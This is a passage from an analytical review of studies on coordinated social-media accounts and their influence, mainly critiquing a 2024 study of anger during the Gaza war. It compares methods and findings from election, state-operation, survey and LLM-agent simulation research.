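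Chance alone can produce three groups of users, two of them extreme, when there are few tweets per user. Suppose that half of everyone's tweets score 0.9 for anger and half score 0.1, in random order, and that nobody's anger changes. With one tweet before the interaction and one after, a quarter of users will have a delta of 0.8, a quarter −0.8 and half zero. With ten tweets on each side, about three-quarters of users would have a delta within 0.16 of zero. Chance would explain why the extremes grew from the first interaction to the third only if users had fewer tweets around the later ones, and the paper doesn't report the number of tweets per user.

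A real split is also possible, but coordinated accounts need not be the cause, because people on opposite sides of a conflict react differently to the same event. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) describes such a case after Iran fired missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024. Within a week, the share of negative posts rose from 30% to 45% in pro-Israel channels and fell from 31% to 22% in pro-Palestinian ones.

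The fall in average anger over three days and the rise over a week also have a simpler explanation than a change of mood around the fourth day. The longer window appears to cover more time both before and after the interaction, so the two deltas have different baselines. For example, a user's tweets might average 0.30 for anger early in the week before an interaction, 0.50 in the last three days before it, and 0.45 on every day of the week after. If the user tweets equally often each day, the three-day delta is −0.05 and the one-week delta is about 0.06, although the user's anger was constant after the interaction. Anyone who retweets a coordinated account because the news has just made them angry could show this pattern.

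Dey and colleagues also quote tweets from two users. After the first interaction, one user accused a politician called Bernie of "selective faux outrage", and after the third shared a headline about Angelina Jolie's "heartfelt post for peace". The team counts this as a decrease in anger, but the second tweet is mostly a headline someone else wrote. The other user, their example of a significant increase, demanded after the first interaction that the universities lose their funding for "Jew-hating academia", and after the third swore about teachers and parents "pushing their agenda". Most readers would probably call both tweets angry.

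## Other tests of the same question, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, several months after the Gaza paper appeared, Luceri warned that coordinated activity might "create an illusion of public consensus" and influence what susceptible people do online and offline, perhaps even how they vote. His group had found 34 coordinated accounts promoting Donald Trump's campaign, according to Lee (2024) in *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*. The team had seen X users share the network's websites thousands of times a day, but this didn't establish the effects Luceri warned about, because share counts don't measure whether anyone came to think or act differently.

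### What users wrote after different kinds of contact

In *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity*, Loru, Cinelli and colleagues (2024) looked for such a change in 11 million tweets from the month before the UK election of December 2019. To find coordinated accounts, they took the 1% of users who retweeted most, scored how closely each one's retweets matched the others', and flagged those with scores above the median. Like the Gaza study's 5% cutoff, this rule always flags some accounts.

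The team checked by hand and found 12 false positives, including the accounts of BBC News and the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn. They removed these because such popular accounts would have inflated the number of interactions with coordinated accounts. Dey and colleagues do not report removing any such accounts, and a handful among the 1,034 could explain much of the reach they measured.

Loru and colleagues then put each ordinary user's activity in chronological order and paired every run of interactions with the tweets the user wrote next. They kept only runs in which the user had interacted solely with coordinated accounts or solely with other accounts. They scored each tweet for toxicity with Perspective, a widely used classifier. The score is roughly the probability that a reader would find the tweet rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The table gives the average toxicity of what users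 wrote.

| Tweets the user had just interacted with | From coordinated accounts | From other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.192 | 0.212 |
| Only toxic tweets (score above 0.6) | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| Only non-toxic tweets | 0.191 | 0.211 |

Overall, users were slightly less toxic after contact with coordinated accounts. Toxic tweets were followed by more toxicity when they came from coordinated accounts, but the 95% confidence intervals (0.220 to 0.250 and 0.221 to 0.236) overlap heavily. The team concluded that coordination played only a minor role.

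The same figures could also mean that toxic tweets have a stronger effect when coordinated accounts post them, a less reassuring possibility that the paper does not discuss. Users were 0.045 more toxic after toxic tweets than after non-toxic ones when the tweets came from coordinated accounts, but only 0.018 more toxic when they came from other accounts (the last row subtracted from the one above it). The difference might instead come from the users, since people who interact with polite coordinated accounts may be unusually polite themselves.

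This design addresses two weaknesses in the Gaza study's before-and-after comparison. Both groups of tweets come from the same month of campaigning, so a general rise in bad temper before the election would affect both. Both also follow an interaction, so the tendency to retweet and post more when the news is upsetting should not favour either group.

But users still chose whom to interact with. Loyal party supporters may retweet coordinated accounts and also write less toxic tweets, without one causing the other. The Gaza study compared users with themselves, which removes lasting differences between people. A stronger test would combine the two designs, as Chuai and colleagues did in their study of corrections on X. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) instead uses the content and emotions of tweets by users and their contacts as statistical stand-ins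 for unmeasured causes of both contact and later opinions. This works only if the stand-ins capture those causes well enough.

Toxicity is also a different outcome from those in the Gaza study. A tweet can express fear or grief without being rude, so the UK result doesn't contradict a rise in sadness or fear. The result is more relevant to anger, though angry tweets aren't always rude either.

Loru and colleagues also used hourly averages to test whether the toxicity of the coordinated tweets that users interacted with helped predict the toxicity of what ordinary users wrote, beyond what the users' own earlier toxicity predicted. The result was not significant (p = 0.31), but it was significant when they included interactions with all accounts (p = 0.005). Coordinated accounts supplied fewer tweets per hour, which makes their hourly average noisier and any real link harder to detect.

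The content of messages may matter more than whether their senders coordinate. Sartori, Tardelli and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into using temporal coordinated behaviour*, studied users who moved from one coordinated community to another during the same UK election. The messages these users received differed in 54 linguistic features from those other users received on the same topics. Loaded language, exaggeration, doubt and flag-waving were among the techniques most relevant to the moves. But people who are already changing their minds may seek out different messages, so this comparison doesn't show that the messages caused the moves.

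### The same war with a stricter threshold

Dey, Luceri and Ferrara also co-authored the 2026 study of the Gaza war by Elmas and colleagues. It looked again at which accounts coordinated, how they wrote and whether anyone else engaged with what they promoted. It did not test whether contact with coordinated accounts changed organic users, so it did not retest the 2024 paper's central claim.

The team measured how similar accounts were in whom they retweeted and in the hashtags, links, words and images they used. They kept only the strongest 0.001% of connections between similar accounts and ignored any group with fewer than six members. That left 541 accounts in 11 groups, or 1.1% of the accounts with any measurable similarity, compared with the 5% that Dey and colleagues flagged. The 2023 method had outperformed the older approach of deleting weak connections on known operations, but deleting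 them lowers the risk of flagging people who merely followed the same news.

Several of the groups look more like open campaigning than covert manipulation. Accounts in one group posted an identical call for restraint from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that promoted the campaign under its own name. Another group retweeted messages about peace from Ahmadiyya Muslim community accounts, and a third asked for Starlink internet access for Gaza during a communications blackout. But the accounts that posted the Quaker text did little else but retweet heavily, and Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of retweet bots may have joined in.

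Other groups looked more suspicious. The largest mainly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, though the team had no proof that Iran ran it. Of 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted, the researchers judged 12 misleading, and all 12 came from three groups. One post falsely reported that Shani Louk, whom Hamas had abducted, was alive in a Gaza hospital. The Gaza study's measures would count an organic user's retweet of either that report or a Quaker petition as contact with coordinated accounts.

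Elmas and colleagues report that the promoted accounts generally received little engagement from outside the groups promoting them, which suggests that the campaigns had limited reach among organic users. Some of their percentages fit this poorly. The Indonesian news account SoftWarNews got only 6% of its retweets from the group promoting it, and the Indian fact-checking organisation DFRAC got 29%, so outsiders supplied most of the retweets in both cases. The claim makes more sense if it means that outside retweets were few in total.

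The later study does not directly check the reach figures from 2024 either. Dey and colleagues counted retweets of the coordinated accounts' own tweets, while the later study counted retweets of the people those accounts promoted, whether or not they were coordinating with anybody.

### Why the two Gaza studies disagree about anger

In the 2024 study, coordinated accounts expressed more anger than organic users. In the 2026 study, only one of the 11 groups, the one that copied the Quaker text, expressed significantly more anger. Three groups expressed significantly more fear. The studies differ in so many ways that neither result refutes the other.

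| | Dey and colleagues | Elmas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3.3 million, all English | 4.6 million, 93.5% English |
| Dates in 2023 | 1 September to 1 November | almost all 7 October to 15 December |
| Flagged accounts | 1,034 | 541 |
| Comparison with other users | all flagged accounts together | each of 11 groups separately |
| Emotion model | 11 emotions, several can be high at once | six emotions and a neutral class |

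The emotion model may explain much of the disagreement. In the 2026 results, eight of the eleven groups had a higher median fear score and a lower median anger score than other users, and the other three showed the reverse. This pattern would be expected if the model's scores for each tweet add up to 1, as they usually do in models that assign each text to one category, because a higher fear score would then require a lower score in another category. A tweet that is both furious and frightened could score 0.8 on both emotions in the 2024 model, but if the scores had to add up to 1 and the two were equal, neither could exceed 0.5. The higher fear and lower anger may therefore be largely one result.

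There are reasons to be cautious about the fear scores. Even users outside the groups had a median of 0.61. The highest median, 0.93, came from 11 accounts that mostly retweeted Islamic greetings from the Pakistani organisation Tanzeem-e-Islami. Elmas and colleagues link this score to urgent appeals about Gaza, but they warn that the model may be less accurate in Arabic and Urdu.

The choice of accounts could also matter. In a pooled comparison, a large angry group can outweigh several calm ones, and the looser 2024 cutoff may have included angry people who were not coordinating. The later dataset also included only tweets that mentioned both a term such as Gaza or Palestine and a term for Israel, which would exclude many tweets about bombs or missiles that could match the 2024 keywords.

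Running both emotion models on the accounts from both studies would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models. Neither paper reports such a test or the number of accounts that appear in both studies. The 2026 paper doesn't cite the 2024 paper, although they share three authors and a DARPA contract.

### Influence differs between campaigns

A single figure for how far "coordinated accounts" reach may not mean much. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) compared the UK election with state-backed operations that Twitter had identified. For the UK, they used cascades, trees showing who probably retweeted a tweet from whom. They divided the number of ordinary users who retweeted directly from coordinated accounts by the most that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached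 from any positions in the tree.

In an invented example, two people retweet an ordinary user's tweet. Six users then retweet it from the first person, and one other user retweets it from the second. If the second person is the only coordinated account, it has reached one user but would have reached six in the first person's position. Its score is therefore 1/6, or 17%. In the larger UK cascades, coordinated accounts often reached only about 10% of the possible maximum.

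This seems to conflict with earlier work on the same cascades. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025; journal version 2022), Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues found that coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than other accounts and drew in slightly more users. Both results can be true, because an account can do better than its peers and still be far from the best possible position.

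The maximum may also be unfairly high. Cinelli and colleagues kept only tweets written by accounts that were not coordinated, so no coordinated account could occupy the author's position, which may well be the best one in many cascades.

For the state-backed operations, Di Marco and colleagues simulated how a message would spread through networks of past retweets. The operation's accounts started with the message, and each account that received it had a single 30% chance of passing it to each neighbour. The researchers then repeated the simulation, this time starting from the same number of accounts in the network's densely connected core.

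Operation accounts spread the message further than the core accounts did in most of the Iranian campaigns and in Ecuador's. Cuba's accounts also did well, while those from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. The number of accounts in an operation did not explain the differences (r = 0.14, p = 0.61), which suggests that the accounts' positions in the network mattered. When the team built cascades from these networks and applied the first method, most operations again scored well, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the low UK scores.

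The simulations estimate how far a message could travel, but don't measure actual spread or effects on readers. They treat every tie as equally strong and ignore both the content of posts and how the platform ranks them. None of the campaigns concerns Gaza, so the results can't establish whether the accounts in the 2024 study had high or low influence, but they do show that generalising from one conflict to another is risky.

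### From posts to attitudes

Researchers had already tried to link exposure to people's opinions when they studied Russia's campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the campaign. They matched the answers to posts and retweets from the accounts these users followed, which let them count Russian posts that users might have seen without interacting with them.

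Twitter reported 288 million views of the Russian accounts' content over ten weeks and 1.4 million direct interactions with it. If the two figures cover roughly the same period and accounts, there were about 200 views for every interaction. The Gaza study could observe interactions but not views.

One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents did. During the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

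Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and positions on issues, perceived polarisation or voting. They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation. For voting, they estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

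These results weaken the assumption that a campaign with millions of views must have changed many minds. They don't rule out smaller effects, or larger ones among people whom this campaign rarely reached. The researchers stress that the relationships may not be causal, since exposure was not random. A tweet can frighten someone without changing their vote, so the study provides little evidence about the emotions that Dey and colleagues measured.

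An experiment can remove the problem of people choosing what they see by assigning content to them. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) does this to study attitudes towards China. It compares people who watch TikTok videos by pro-China influencers or Chinese state media with a placebo group. Participants engaged with the influencers' videos for longer than with the placebo videos, but that alone does not show that the videos persuaded them.

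### Simulated ordinary users

Luceri's group has also studied influence without human participants. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small artificial social network in which a language model controlled every account. Some accounts had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The rest played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary users leaned towards the campaign's views and half against. The paper cites the Gaza study as grounds for expecting coordinated content to spread beyond the campaign, although that study did not examine AI-generated content.

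The main experiment had 50 agents and ran ten times under each of three conditions. In the first, the campaign's agents knew only their goal; in the second, they also knew who their teammates were; in the third, they held regular discussions to agree on a strategy. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first condition, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. Their comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse as its agents became better organised.

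Ordinary agents who already leaned towards the campaign adopted its hashtag sooner and after fewer exposures than those who opposed the campaign. The share of original posts with the hashtag also rose from 42% to 54%, but this figure apparently includes the campaign's own posts, so it overstates how much ordinary agents changed.

Orlando and colleagues did not measure ordinary agents' emotions before and after contact. The nearest result is the average sentiment of ordinary agents' comments, which was 0.64 or 0.65 in every condition, so it barely changed as the campaign became better organised. They compared only different kinds of campaign, so their results can't show what the simulated users would have done without one. Running the same network without a campaign could have shown this, which none of the observational studies could do. Campaign accounts were also far more common than in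 the Gaza data. They made up 20% of the population in a larger run with 500 agents, whereas Dey and colleagues flagged 0.08% of users.
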